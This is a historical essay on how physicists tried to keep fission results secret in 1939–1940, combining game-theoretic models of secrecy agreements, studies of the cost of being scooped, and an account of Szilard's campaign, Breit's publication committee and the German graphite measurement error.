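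Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often prevent the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of later testing will catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where nobody has built such checks. Publishing a secret is an extreme case because nobody can withdraw it later.

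The formula also assumes that the parties judge independently, but scientists who read the same journals and had the same teachers do not. Suppose each party has a 1 percent chance of publishing any given result, except that for one result in ten, a misleading argument appeals to everybody and raises the chance to 41 percent. The average is still 5 percent, but 20 parties now lose 26 percent of their secrets rather than 64 percent, because their mistakes fall on the same few results. Shared errors also make voting less useful. A reader commenting on Hornbein's essay noted that if most people take their opinion from one guru, their majority amounts to one opinion. Szilard faced a mild form of this problem, since Fermi, Bohr and the French team all doubted that a bomb was near.

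### Trust

So far we have assumed that every party cares only about the common good. Most scientists also care about credit, which gives them a reason to publish even when they agree that publication is dangerous. Let *V* be what a party gains by withholding rather than publishing when all the others withhold too, and let *L* be what it loses by withholding when someone else publishes first. If *q* is the chance that all the others withhold, then a party does better by withholding only if *qV* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, or equivalently, if *q* is greater than *L*/(*V* + *L*).

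Suppose six laboratories are each 90 percent sure that any given one of the others will keep quiet. The chance that all five others will is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If *L* is twice *V*, a laboratory needs that chance to be at least 67 percent to keep quiet itself, so it publishes. The other five make the same calculation, so all six publish, although each would have preferred that everyone keep quiet. They would all have kept quiet if they had been 93 percent sure of each other, or if the group had had four members instead of six.

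An open refusal damages voluntary secrecy more than general doubt does. Once a laboratory knows that another will publish, *q* is zero, and it loses *L* by withholding, however highly it values the secret. This was roughly Columbia's position after Joliot's one-line reply.

Economists call a situation like this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z*, an online glossary, gives payoffs for the hunters. If we replace the hunters with two laboratories, one laboratory's payoffs are as follows.

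| | The other withholds | The other publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **It withholds** | 5 | 0 |
| **It publishes** | 4 | 2 |

Here *V* is 5 − 4 = 1 and *L* is 2 − 0 = 2, so each laboratory again has to be two-thirds sure that the other will keep silent. Each does best to do what it expects the other to do, so either silence or publication can sustain itself. Both laboratories prefer silence, but they need a measure of trust to get there, as Brian Skyrms writes of the hunters in *The Stag Hunt*. An organizer can supply some of that trust by showing each member who else has joined, which Pegram didn't know when he decided for Columbia.

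This would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where the uncooperative move benefits a player whatever the other one does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. If the 4 in the table were a 6, *V* would be −1, and a laboratory certain of its rival's silence would do best to publish and take all the credit.

Withholding becomes a prisoner's dilemma when a party values being the only one to publish more than its own share of the safety. A physicist who expects to live where the bombs would fall has a large share, while someone who thinks the bomb impossible, or expects it to fall on other people, has a small one. The reward for publishing grows if the discovery can make money. Both games can therefore exist within one agreement, with some members who only need reassurance and others who would publish in any case. Stopping the second group requires a penalty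 for publishing or a smaller reward for it.

A dated certificate of priority, such as the journals would have given under Szilard's plan, helps with both. If it reduces *L* from 2*V* to *V*/2, a laboratory needs to be only 33 percent sure that the others will all withhold their results, so at 59 percent it withholds its own. It would still do so with ten others, each 90 percent reliable. With 20 others, *q* falls to 12 percent and it publishes even with the certificate. The certificate also makes publishing alone less attractive, because the others can prove that they had the result too.

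But whoever keeps the certificates learns the secret. *From ciphers to confidentiality*, a study of secrecy in science, describes how scientists and inventors have worried that editors and referees might steal their claims, and that patent clerks might steal or leak them.

### What second place costs

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much a scientist loses by coming second. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit three-dimensional protein structures. Each deposit is dated immediately but usually stays hidden for two to six months, until about the time the biologists publish their paper on it. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams deposited the same structure before any of them could see a rival's. They counted the team whose structure was released first as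 the winner.

The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning ones, or 44 percent of the total for both. They were also nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. These teams had something close to Szilard's certificate, a dated record that they had done the work independently, and they kept most of the credit that the winners received. But they were only months behind. Top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper they had not already received when the rival paper came out, which suggests that a certificate works best if the journal already has the manuscript. Some journals will now still consider scooped papers during a grace period.

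Biologists think the danger is much greater than this. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine that they had just submitted a paper. On average, they estimated a 27 percent chance of being scooped before publication, when the true figure was 3 percent, and expected a scoop to take away 59 percent of their citations, when the actual loss was 21 percent. Suppose a laboratory in the earlier example believes that *L* is twice *V* but has exaggerated it as much as the biologists exaggerated the loss of citations. The real *L* is then about 0.7*V*, and the laboratory needs to be only 42 percent sure of the others instead of 67 percent. If its confidence lies between those two figures, it would publish out of a mistaken fear, and an organizer could change its mind with accurate figures alone.

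Being scooped also hurts some scientists more than others. Scooped newcomers received 34 percent fewer citations to their later work, while scooped veterans received 16 percent fewer. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one to publication, it received 65 percent of the two papers' citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received 46 percent. Junior members therefore stand to lose more by keeping the same agreement, and one of them may publish even when a senior colleague who sees the same danger would hold back.

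### Waiting

A party that withholds a result has to keep deciding to withhold it. If each of *n* parties publishes at a constant rate of *r* per year, the secret lasts an average of 1/(*nr*) years. At a rate of 0.1 per year, one party would keep the secret for an average of ten years, five parties for two years, and 20 parties for six months. The chance that the secret lasts at least a year is 61 percent with five parties and 14 percent with 20.

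Because the rate is constant, an agreement that has lasted three years is no safer in its fourth. Economists have used the same memoryless assumption in models of patent races since about 1980. If five parties start with the secret and no others reach it, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting two years. If five more parties reach it each year, the chance falls to 14 percent.

Some parties may also be more likely to publish than the average suggests. Suppose four of the five would each publish at a rate of 0.02 a year, and the fifth at 0.42. The expected wait is still two years, but persuading the fifth never to publish would raise it to 12.5 years. An organizer with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the party most likely to publish, as Szilard might have done by making a definite request to Joliot in February 1939.

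How quickly a scientist publishes depends partly on how many rivals they expect. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who make a breakthrough in private and choose how long to develop it before claiming priority. In a related model in *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), researchers wait less if the winner takes more of the credit or a rival is more likely to be in the race.

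Hill and Stein then tested their model on the Protein Data Bank. They used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract, assuming that promising proteins draw more rivals. They then measured the time between collecting the experimental data and depositing the structure. Scientists took about 1.8 years on the least promising proteins and two and a half months (11 percent) less on the most promising ones. The work on the promising proteins was also lower in quality.

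Promising proteins might have been different to work on, so Hill and Stein compared these teams with publicly funded groups that map proteins for general use and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. Those groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others. Using them as the baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened the work by more than four months, or 20 percent.

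Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results. They told some that a rival team was almost certainly doing the same work, and others that it almost certainly was not. Those without a rival expected to take 17 months to submit a paper, and those with one expected to take 11. Only 309 of about 3,000 biologists answered, and they were predicting how they would act in an imagined situation. But when Hill and Stein asked researchers in other fields too, for a total of 8,237 answers, the threat of a rival shortened the expected time in every field.

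None of these scientists had agreed to withhold anything, so the studies measure only the pressure to publish that an agreement would have to resist. But if rivals speed up a withholding party as much as they speed up the biologists in the experiment, each party's rate of publishing rises by about half. Twenty parties would then keep a secret for an average of four months instead of six. Each additional party would shorten that time further, both by adding another chance of publication and by making the others hurry.

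Scientists who care less about priority do not necessarily keep secrets longer. The public groups deposited their protein structures about seven months after collecting the data, while other teams took 20 months. The public groups usually had no paper to write and worked on simpler proteins, but they also saw releasing results quickly as their job. A scientist with that attitude may not want a certificate of priority and may still refuse to withhold anything.

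All three calculations assume that the secret keeps its full value until someone publishes and then loses all of it. But in March 1939, Szilard still wanted to protect the number of neutrons after the first French note. The calculations also treat the number of independent deciders as fixed, although an organizer may be able to reduce it. If 20 laboratories can publish only through three journals whose editors have all joined the agreement, even the most impatient laboratory cannot end the secrecy just by submitting a paper.

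## How American physicists made secrecy hold in 1940

After Columbia published its neutron papers in April 1939, American physicists went on publishing nearly everything they learned about fission for another year. By the summer of 1940, a committee of physicists was reading papers on uranium before publication and holding back the dangerous ones, without any legal authority. Joliot's refusal had ended Szilard's international plan, and MIRI's *New report*, a summary of a study of Szilard by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, dates the end of most of his secrecy effort to that refusal. But Szilard kept trying to persuade his American colleagues, and he eventually got most of what he wanted from them.

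### The war and the uranium committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission and on anything else with a possible military use. Physicists in the United States, the Soviet Union and other neutral countries published almost as freely as before, according to Weart. Joliot's laboratory had stopped publishing because of the war, so an American agreement no longer depended on his consent.

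Szilard hoped that Washington would take care of the American side. That autumn, after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein that Szilard had drafted, President Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. When Szilard raised secrecy with Briggs, he proposed something that was not in the 1939 telegram, which was to compensate physicists who gave up publication before they had made a name. He suggested supplementing their university salaries, perhaps from a special fund. Weart supposes that Szilard was answering objections from younger men at Columbia. Under the 1939 plan, an editor would have kept such a man's dated manuscript, which might one day prove his discovery but would not help him find a post in the meantime.

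The committee did very little, and the government set no rules for what anyone could publish on uranium. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard recalls that Briggs at first meant to leave him and Fermi, two of the physicists who knew most about the subject, out of the committee's spring meeting because it was secret. They did attend, on 27 April 1940, and Szilard pressed for action on publications. Briggs asked him to delay one of his own papers, but the only suggestion for the whole field came from Admiral Harold Bowen, a naval observer, who proposed that uranium scientists impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

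By then a bomb looked less remote than it had a year earlier. Smyth mentions two pieces of news from before the meeting. Physicists had found that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a rare form of the element, so anyone planning a bomb knew what material to separate. The other news was a report that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was now reserved for uranium research.

### Papers held back one at a time

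Szilard had already started withholding his own work. In February 1940 he finished a long paper on a nuclear reactor made of uranium and carbon, in which the carbon would slow the neutrons so that they caused more fissions. He concluded that it would probably work. In his correspondence with the *Physical Review*, he asked the journal not to publish the paper until he released it, and its publications manager agreed to keep the manuscript in her New York office rather than send it to the printer. In April the editor, John Tate, accepted the paper and asked him to shorten it. Szilard now had a date of receipt and an editor's approval without publication, which is what his group had proposed to Joliot for everyone.

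Weart describes withholding the paper as the one step toward secrecy that was entirely within Szilard's power, but until the April meeting Szilard was also using the paper to bargain with the government. By his own account, he went to see Einstein and proposed telling the government that he would publish unless it asked him not to and took some action on chain reactions. He told Tate in February that he did not think a government request for delay was very likely. Einstein passed the proposal on in March, and it helped to bring about the April meeting, where Briggs made the request. On 23 May Szilard passed the request on to Tate, asking him to delay both the long paper and a shorter version.

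In late April, Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who had worked with Fermi on fission from the beginning, to hold back his doctoral thesis. It dealt with how uranium absorbs neutrons, and the printer had already set it in type. Szilard had wanted a fund for unestablished physicists like Anderson.

Fermi was harder to persuade. He and Anderson had found that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons, which a uranium and carbon reactor would need in order to work. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But George Pegram, who had decided in favor of publication a year earlier, changed his mind and asked Fermi to keep the result to himself, and Fermi did. (German physicists later got the figure wrong and gave up on carbon.) Pegram could protect the carbon measurement for the time being by persuading one man in his own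 department, because no one else had it yet, whereas in 1939 he could not have kept the neutron result secret without help from Paris.

The last of these papers came from Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton. Turner (1940), in *Letter to Leo Szilard*, enclosed a draft for the *Physical Review* and asked whether he should withhold it. He thought it "wild enough speculation so that it could do no possible harm," but left the decision to others. In the draft, Turner pointed out that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which slow neutrons do not split, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and change in steps into a new element, now called plutonium. He predicted that this element would undergo fission. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium because it is a different element, whereas uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical. Without realizing it, Turner had described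 what Weart calls the easiest route to an atomic bomb.

Szilard replied at once that his own reactor paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. This overstated a single request from Briggs, but it persuaded Turner to ask the journal to delay his paper.

This depended on Szilard finding the right person in time. He could argue with Anderson and Fermi because they worked at Columbia, and Turner had written to him first. In his letter of 23 May he warned Tate that the journal would probably soon receive more papers on the subject, "with or without the request for a delay." He offered to discuss the question with colleagues and then with Briggs.

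### The neptunium letter

On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had produced neptunium, the element between uranium and plutonium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first and most essential step in the process Turner had described in his withheld paper.

McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work on elements heavier than uranium with the problem of fission. As far as Weart's account shows, nobody had asked them to hold it back either, which makes them outsiders rather than defectors or refusers. Ernest Lawrence, the head of their laboratory, had probably heard of Szilard's plan in April 1939, but it had collapsed within days. Tate had also taken part in that plan, and his journal was withholding manuscripts by Szilard and Turner when it printed the neptunium letter. The journal was delaying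 papers when their authors asked it to, and McMillan and Abelson had no reason to ask.

Physicists interested in fission, some of them from Britain, protested, and Weart thinks the protest helped settle the question of secrecy. The case for secrecy did not depend on calling McMillan and Abelson reckless or selfish, which they plainly were not. They were competent physicists who had accidentally given away an important result, and anyone who had not been told what to look for could do the same.

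Turner's prediction that the final product would undergo fission was still unpublished, and Szilard tried to protect it. On 12 July Szilard (1940) wrote to Lawrence that if the new substance split easily under slow neutrons, Berkeley should keep this "a closely guarded secret." He did not know whether anyone there was investigating it. He offered to explain his reasons himself or have them sent through official channels, an offer he could not have made to Joliot. In August he wrote again because he was worried about newspapers. He expected an official request for a delay if Berkeley submitted such a finding to the *Physical Review*, but no one was checking what its scientists told reporters. He had reason to worry, since the *Oakland Tribune* had reported the discovery of neptunium a week before the journal did.

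### Breit's committee

The officials who might ask for a delay were by then working with Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin. Breit had known Szilard and Wigner for years and had discussed secrecy with them at length. He belonged to the physical sciences division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and at a division meeting he proposed controlling what American journals printed about uranium. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to about the beginning of June. Szilard knew by 30 May that the division had appointed people to look into uranium, so Smyth's date is probably right, and the practical arrangements probably followed in June.

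Breit later described the meeting to Weart in a telephone interview (*Gregory Breit*, 1975). Some of those present were skeptical, including the physicist Lee DuBridge, who afterwards admitted to Breit that he had been wrong. The meeting led to a committee on publications. Breit ran its uranium subcommittee, which he named after isotopes, the different forms of an element, to avoid drawing attention to uranium. The full committee, which Smyth calls the Reference Committee, covered every field of possible military interest.

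Breit then wrote to the editors of scientific journals on his own initiative, asking them to send his committee any papers related to fission before printing them. The request came from an American professor backed by a national scientific body, whereas the 1939 plan had looked to the French like the work of two refugees. Some were surprised, but the editors agreed.

When an editor was unsure about a paper, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the chairman of the Reference Committee. Breit usually mailed it to all the members of his subcommittee, then told the editor their decision. Smyth lists the other members as Jesse Beams, Briggs, Pegram, Harold Urey and Wigner. They let harmless papers go to press, while sensitive ones went only to a limited number of people working on the subject, who could still use the results and look for mistakes. This partly answered an old objection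 to secrecy, that science would go wrong without criticism.

Under the 1939 plan, a paper could be delayed only if its author had heard about the agreement and accepted it. Now the editor could refer a paper to the committee even if its author had never heard of Breit. The committee might still have missed the neptunium letter, because an editor would have had to notice a connection with fission that its authors had not seen. After the June protest, however, editors had an example of what to look for, and Breit could show a doubtful paper to people who knew about Turner's idea.

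The committee also decided who would judge the danger, which the telegram to Halban had left open. Pegram, who had not known in 1939 how many people supported secrecy, was now on the subcommittee.

Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, as a book or in some other form. He offered authors no money, but each paper would carry its original date and an acknowledgment of the author's public spirit. The date would protect the author's priority, as in Szilard's earlier plan, and later readers would learn from the acknowledgment why the paper had appeared so late.

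At the end of May 1940, Szilard proposed to Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Columbia, that a committee keep a list of trustworthy scientists who could talk freely with each other but with nobody else. He wanted to pay his collaborators somewhat more than usual, to make up for the damage to their careers from not publishing. About 12,000 of the 15,000 dollars he wanted immediately would go to salaries. Urey set up an advisory committee in June, with Szilard, Fermi, Teller and Wigner among its members. By Szilard's account, the chairman opened its meeting in Washington by announcing that the committee would be dissolved when the meeting ended. He explained that if the uranium work failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent so much on the advice of people who were not American citizens of long standing.

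Breit's subcommittee did not include Szilard either, and Breit recalled some prejudice against him. Breit trusted the scientists he consulted without any official clearance, but someone senior thought the German-born physicist Hans Bethe might be unreliable, which caused Breit great trouble. The informal arrangement let Breit start within weeks, but it also left room for such suspicion and gave him no set procedure for answering it.

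Weart writes that within a few weeks Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research. Smyth congratulated the country's scientists on "their complete cooperation," though he was writing an official history in 1945, when the government had good reason to be pleased with them. He also mentions that most physicists soon went into war work, which left the committee with almost no papers to consider. The agreement was therefore hardest to maintain in its first months, and after that relatively few people were in a position to break it.

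### What the war made possible

Breit's procedure could not have saved the 1939 plan, because an American committee might have stopped the Columbia papers but could not have kept Joliot from publishing in *Nature*. By 1940 the war had stopped the French laboratory from publishing, and when France fell, Joliot's collaborators escaped to England with their work. The British and the Germans were by then also keeping their results secret. Nobody ever negotiated the all-inclusive agreement that Joliot had wanted, but wartime secrecy in these countries had much the same effect. According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history site, Soviet physicists remained free to publish and to draw conclusions from the American silence.

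The war also changed people's minds. In late April, Szilard still thought it would be hard to get most scientists to cooperate. A month later, after the invasion of the Netherlands and Belgium, he thought the attempt might succeed. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "in many respects essentially on a war basis." German troops were then pursuing what remained of the French army. Breit's letter would probably have been less welcome in January.

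But the war alone was not enough. The neptunium letter came out the day after German troops entered Paris, in a journal whose editor had known about the problem for more than a year. The war also did not persuade everyone. Fermi still thought it absurd to withhold the carbon figure, and kept quiet because Pegram asked him to. The fall of France made most American physicists willing to cooperate, and Breit gave them a way to do so without each having to recognize a dangerous result.

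### From the journals to the Army

In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein says American nuclear secrecy developed gradually through four stages between 1939 and 1943. It began as self-censorship by individuals, then became what he calls community censorship, run through the physics journals. The third stage was civilian secrecy, under government bodies that scientists and other civilians controlled, and the fourth was military secrecy, after the Army took over. Wellerstein also credits Szilard's failed 1939 campaign with preparing physicists for the later system. The earlier experience of the people involved supports this view, since Breit had learned about the problem from Szilard and Wigner, and Tate and Pegram had both dealt with it before.

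The government was involved from early on. Smyth lists Briggs, a federal official and chairman of the uranium committee, as a member of Breit's subcommittee, although Weart writes that physicists ran the procedure with no government participation. In June 1940 Roosevelt moved the uranium committee into the new National Defense Research Committee, under the engineer Vannevar Bush. Breit joined the uranium committee, so he was advising the government on the same research whose publication he controlled. The American Institute of Physics also lists him as a staff member of the Naval Ordnance Laboratory from that year.

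In November 1940, Columbia received a $40,000 contract to continue the uranium and carbon work. Szilard joined the payroll at $4,000 a year, a salary kept low in case the project came to nothing. This was less generous than the compensation he had proposed, but physicists who stopped publishing could increasingly find paid work on secret projects. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects at universities, companies and other institutions.

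The voluntary system continued alongside this one and spread to other subjects. During the war, TIME reported "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications and noted that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. In early 1942 the leaders of the atomic program decided to hand its administration to the Army. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an important reason was that they believed the Army was best prepared to enforce secrecy in wartime.

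How long the purely voluntary stage lasted depends on what counts as voluntary. If it means that the government had no part in the decision, the stage ended for Szilard's own paper by the end of April 1940, less than three months after he submitted it, and never really existed for Breit's committee. If it means that scientists kept quiet about work the government was not paying for, the stage lasted until November 1940 at Columbia and a few months longer at some other universities. The decision to bring in the Army came about twenty months after Breit's letters to the editors. For authors and editors outside the project, the arrangement stayed formally voluntary throughout the war, and Smyth found it still nominally in effect in June 1945.

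By then several important papers had gone through it. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues sent the *Physical Review* a letter in January 1941 reporting what they suspected was element 94, later called plutonium, and Seaborg's group confirmed it in a second letter in March. The January letter, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), was eventually printed with a note that gave the date in 1941 when the journal had received it and said it had been "voluntarily withheld." Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

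APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reconstructs the release from letters in the journal's archive. In March 1946 Tate listed 18 withheld letters and articles on nuclear physics. He had consulted the authors, who favored publication, and he thought the letters revealed nothing that Smyth's official account had not already indicated. He still asked Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, whether to go ahead. Condon agreed that more delay would only harm research, but because the country was so anxious about spies, he advised checking with Richard Tolman, who had led the committee on declassifying the bomb project's work. Tolman replied that a paper belonged to its author and that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone, but he advised asking the Army because an article might violate the Espionage Act. Many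 of the papers appeared in the April issue.

Szilard was also preparing his reactor paper for publication that spring. He asked Tate to change its date from 16 to 21 February because he had corrected a page a few days after submitting it in 1940. He could prove when he made the correction because he had mailed himself a photocopy and kept the postmark. He no longer wanted to decide whether the paper was safe to print, and told Tate that an author should not have that responsibility where national defense was concerned. He checked the paper against the Army's secret declassification guide.

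## What publication and silence each gave away

When Tate printed the withheld papers in 1946, physicists could compare them with what people in other countries had worked out independently. Much of what the papers contained had not stayed secret for long.

### The paper of 22 April 1939

In *Nature* that day, Joliot's team estimated that each fission releases three to four neutrons. Columbia's estimate was two, which meant that a chain reaction would grow only if more than 50 percent of the neutrons caused another fission. With 3.5 neutrons, the midpoint of the French range, the threshold would be 29 percent. The true threshold is 40 percent, so the French estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is. Weart writes that the French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

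Some of them went to their governments. In Britain, the physicist G. P. Thomson decided to warn officials and start experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos of Göttingen wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth of Hamburg wrote to the War Office about the prospect of very powerful explosives. Weart is less sure about the Soviet Union, where Igor Kurchatov and others wrote to the Academy of Sciences about uranium around the same time.

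German officials moved quickly. According to *Piles of piles*, Reed's (2020) survey of early reactor experiments, Joos's letter led to a conference in Berlin on 29 April, which recommended that Germany secure all its uranium and ban exports. Harteck and Groth's letter reached the Army, which assigned the subject to Kurt Diebner, its expert on nuclear physics and explosives. The Army pushed the civilian officials aside when the war began.

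It is unclear how much of this the April paper caused. Reed traces Joos's letter to a talk on fission that his colleague Wilhelm Hanle gave at Göttingen, and does not mention the French, although Hanle may have been discussing their results. Harteck and Groth wrote on 24 April, two days after the date of the issue, so they may have been reacting to the first French note in March. The Germans would probably have written that spring even if Joliot had held back the April paper, but they might not have if Paris and Columbia had both held back everything.

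### How much time an agreement could have bought

Nobody could have kept the idea of a chain reaction secret for long. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer thought of it independently within about a week. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, write that Oppenheimer, at Berkeley, first "proved" that uranium could not split. A few hours later he saw the pulses from the fragments on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he suggested that neutrons should come out as well. He was soon talking about bombs. At Columbia, John Dunning wrote in his notebook on 26 January that such neutrons might keep a reaction going. The next day he added that his group had agreed to keep the matter "rigorously quiet."

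Badash and colleagues conclude that the information could no longer be suppressed by then, because several people often make the same discovery once a field is ready for it. This is convincing for the idea of a chain reaction but less so for the measurement of how many neutrons fission releases. In Copenhagen, a colleague suggested a chain reaction to Otto Frisch, who had just helped to explain fission. Frisch reasoned that uranium deposits could not exist if fission released enough neutrons to sustain one, and he dropped the matter. A neutron count might have changed his mind, but only groups in Paris and at Columbia were then attempting one.

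Each of those laboratories needed roughly six weeks. If both had kept quiet, a German laboratory that started on the problem in mid-April could have had an answer by early June, about two and a half months after the first French note appeared. If no German had tried until the Army called its physicists together on 16 September, the answer would have come at the end of October, more than seven months after the note. A successful agreement might therefore have delayed the news by roughly two to eight months. The delay could have been longer, since the Army might never have called that meeting without Harteck and Groth's letter, or shorter, since a laboratory in a neutral country might have published first.

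Under Szilard's plan, cooperating laboratories in Britain would have received the manuscripts before publication, so the delay would mostly have affected Germany. Germany still had no working reactor when the war ended, and a later start would have changed little, but Szilard could not have known that in 1939.

### The carbon figure

The strongest case for secrecy is Weart's argument about carbon. In the spring of 1940, Fermi kept to himself the finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The following January, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption. German physicists gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen, but they never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

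Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the size of the target that each nucleus presents to a passing neutron. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist on the German project, had assumed a value of 3 millibarns for carbon. His colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a reactor made of alternating plates of uranium and carbon would stop multiplying neutrons if the value reached 7.8 millibarns.

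Bothe and Jensen built a graphite sphere 110 centimeters across, put a neutron source in the middle and lowered the sphere into water. They counted slow neutrons at different depths, with and without a cadmium cover to keep out those returning from the water, to calculate how far neutrons spread before the graphite absorbed them. This distance, the diffusion length, was 36 centimeters instead of the 61 that Heisenberg's value implied, which corresponded to a cross section of 9.2 millibarns. To check for impurities, they burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash. The ash absorbed 7 percent of the neutrons that reached it. If impurities had explained the whole difference, it would have absorbed about 25 percent. They therefore put the cross section of carbon itself at 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1, which left almost no margin.

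*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) explains what misled them. The graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and much of it escaped as vapor during the burning. Bothe had assumed that anything that survived the graphite furnace at 2,400°C would also survive a fire at 700°C. Fermi ran into the same problem within two weeks of him. He burned some American graphite, and the ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as he expected from a separate measurement of the graphite's boron. Szilard guessed that the boron was boiling off, but the physicist who had measured it disagreed.

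Both sides also used too low a value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, so their absorption figures were about 20 percent too high. Park and colleagues recalculated the figures with modern data. The last column of the table gives the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities together.

| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure (millibarns) | Impurities as boron (parts per million) |
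|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon's AGX graphite | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer Carbon's graphite | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon's AGOT graphite, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | none | 3.2 | none |

Bothe's result was wrong for pure carbon, though close to right for the impure graphite he had. Historians disagree about how much the error mattered. Reed calls it an experimental error that pushed the Germans toward heavy water. Ord calls graphite a surprisingly important stumbling block and says the Germans never discovered the mistake. The German reports that Park and colleagues translated contradict Ord's claim that the mistake went undiscovered. In April 1941, Hanle found boron in the Siemens graphite and wrote that it might explain Bothe's result. In February 1942, Army reviewers accepted that the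 true absorption of carbon was probably lower, but they still rejected carbon because they thought it practically impossible to make any purer.

Park and colleagues largely agree with that decision. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke, a solid that oil refiners produce, at the Kendall company in Pennsylvania. In May 1942, a test with graphite made from it gave a *k* of 0.995, just short of a self-sustaining reaction. National Carbon then made still purer graphite under the highest priority in American war production. Siemens had used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and then increasingly had to use coke from coal, which the German steel industry also needed badly.

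A carbon reactor also needs far more uranium than a heavy-water reactor, about 50 tonnes compared with one or two by Ord's figures. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, the German project had only a small amount of uranium. In December 1941, with German troops in trouble outside Moscow, the Army told its physicists that it could justify the work only if they were certain it would be useful in the foreseeable future. It soon cut the funding and handed the project back to civilians.

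Fermi's value of 3.0 was close to the modern one, although Park and colleagues think he got it largely by luck, through errors in the design of his experiment. If he had published it in the summer of 1940, the Germans would have seen a measurement that matched Heisenberg's assumption, and they would have had good reason to suspect Bothe's graphite when his higher result came in. But Hanle suspected the graphite within three months without Fermi's help. Heisenberg had also doubted in February 1940 that carbon would work even at a value of 3, at least without the plates that Höcker went on to study.

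The best argument for Weart's view is about timing. If the Germans had known Fermi's figure, they might have started looking for purer graphite more than a year before the Army lost interest. Joos had already found that carbon made from sugar contained almost no boron and had suggested ordering a few kilograms. After the war, a former Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied purer graphite for research at any time. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant purifying it with more heat, which drives off other impurities but leaves the boron. In any case, a few kilograms would have been enough to settle the figure, but a reactor needed hundreds of tonnes. The secrecy probably denied Germany a chance to reconsider carbon, but it is unlikely to have prevented a German reactor.

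The silence also had a downside for the Allies. The British followed the lead of the French physicists who had fled to England, who preferred heavy water. According to Ord, the British had also measured graphite wrongly and learned of the mistake only when the Americans told them.

### Published results that nobody used

Soviet physicists correctly worked out how well graphite slows neutrons and, Ord notes, published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940. A German physicist could have read it before Bothe built his sphere, but as far as Ord can tell, nobody who needed the result noticed it. This is a problem for Weart's argument because one correct assessment was in print and had no effect, although a paper by Fermi would surely have drawn more readers.

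The Soviet physicists also made little use of their own result. They considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and carbon, which can sustain a chain reaction only with enriched uranium. In 1943, spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. The Soviet physicists then tried other layouts and almost immediately found one that works, with lumps of uranium spaced through the carbon.

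Much the same happened with McMillan and Abelson's neptunium letter of June 1940. The scientists in Britain who protested about it already knew why it mattered. It gave the Soviet Union very little at the time, because Soviet physicists missed it until 1943, when spies told them about plutonium. They then went back to the letter, which was still in the library, and found useful details in it.

Keeping Turner's paper on plutonium secret gained very little time against Germany. Ord dates the same idea in Germany to July 1940, about two months after Turner sent his draft to Szilard. The Germans had isolated neptunium by May 1941, but their neutron source was too weak to make a detectable amount of plutonium. The British had the idea in early 1941. The Soviet Union got it only in 1943, from spies, so the secret lasted nearly three years there.

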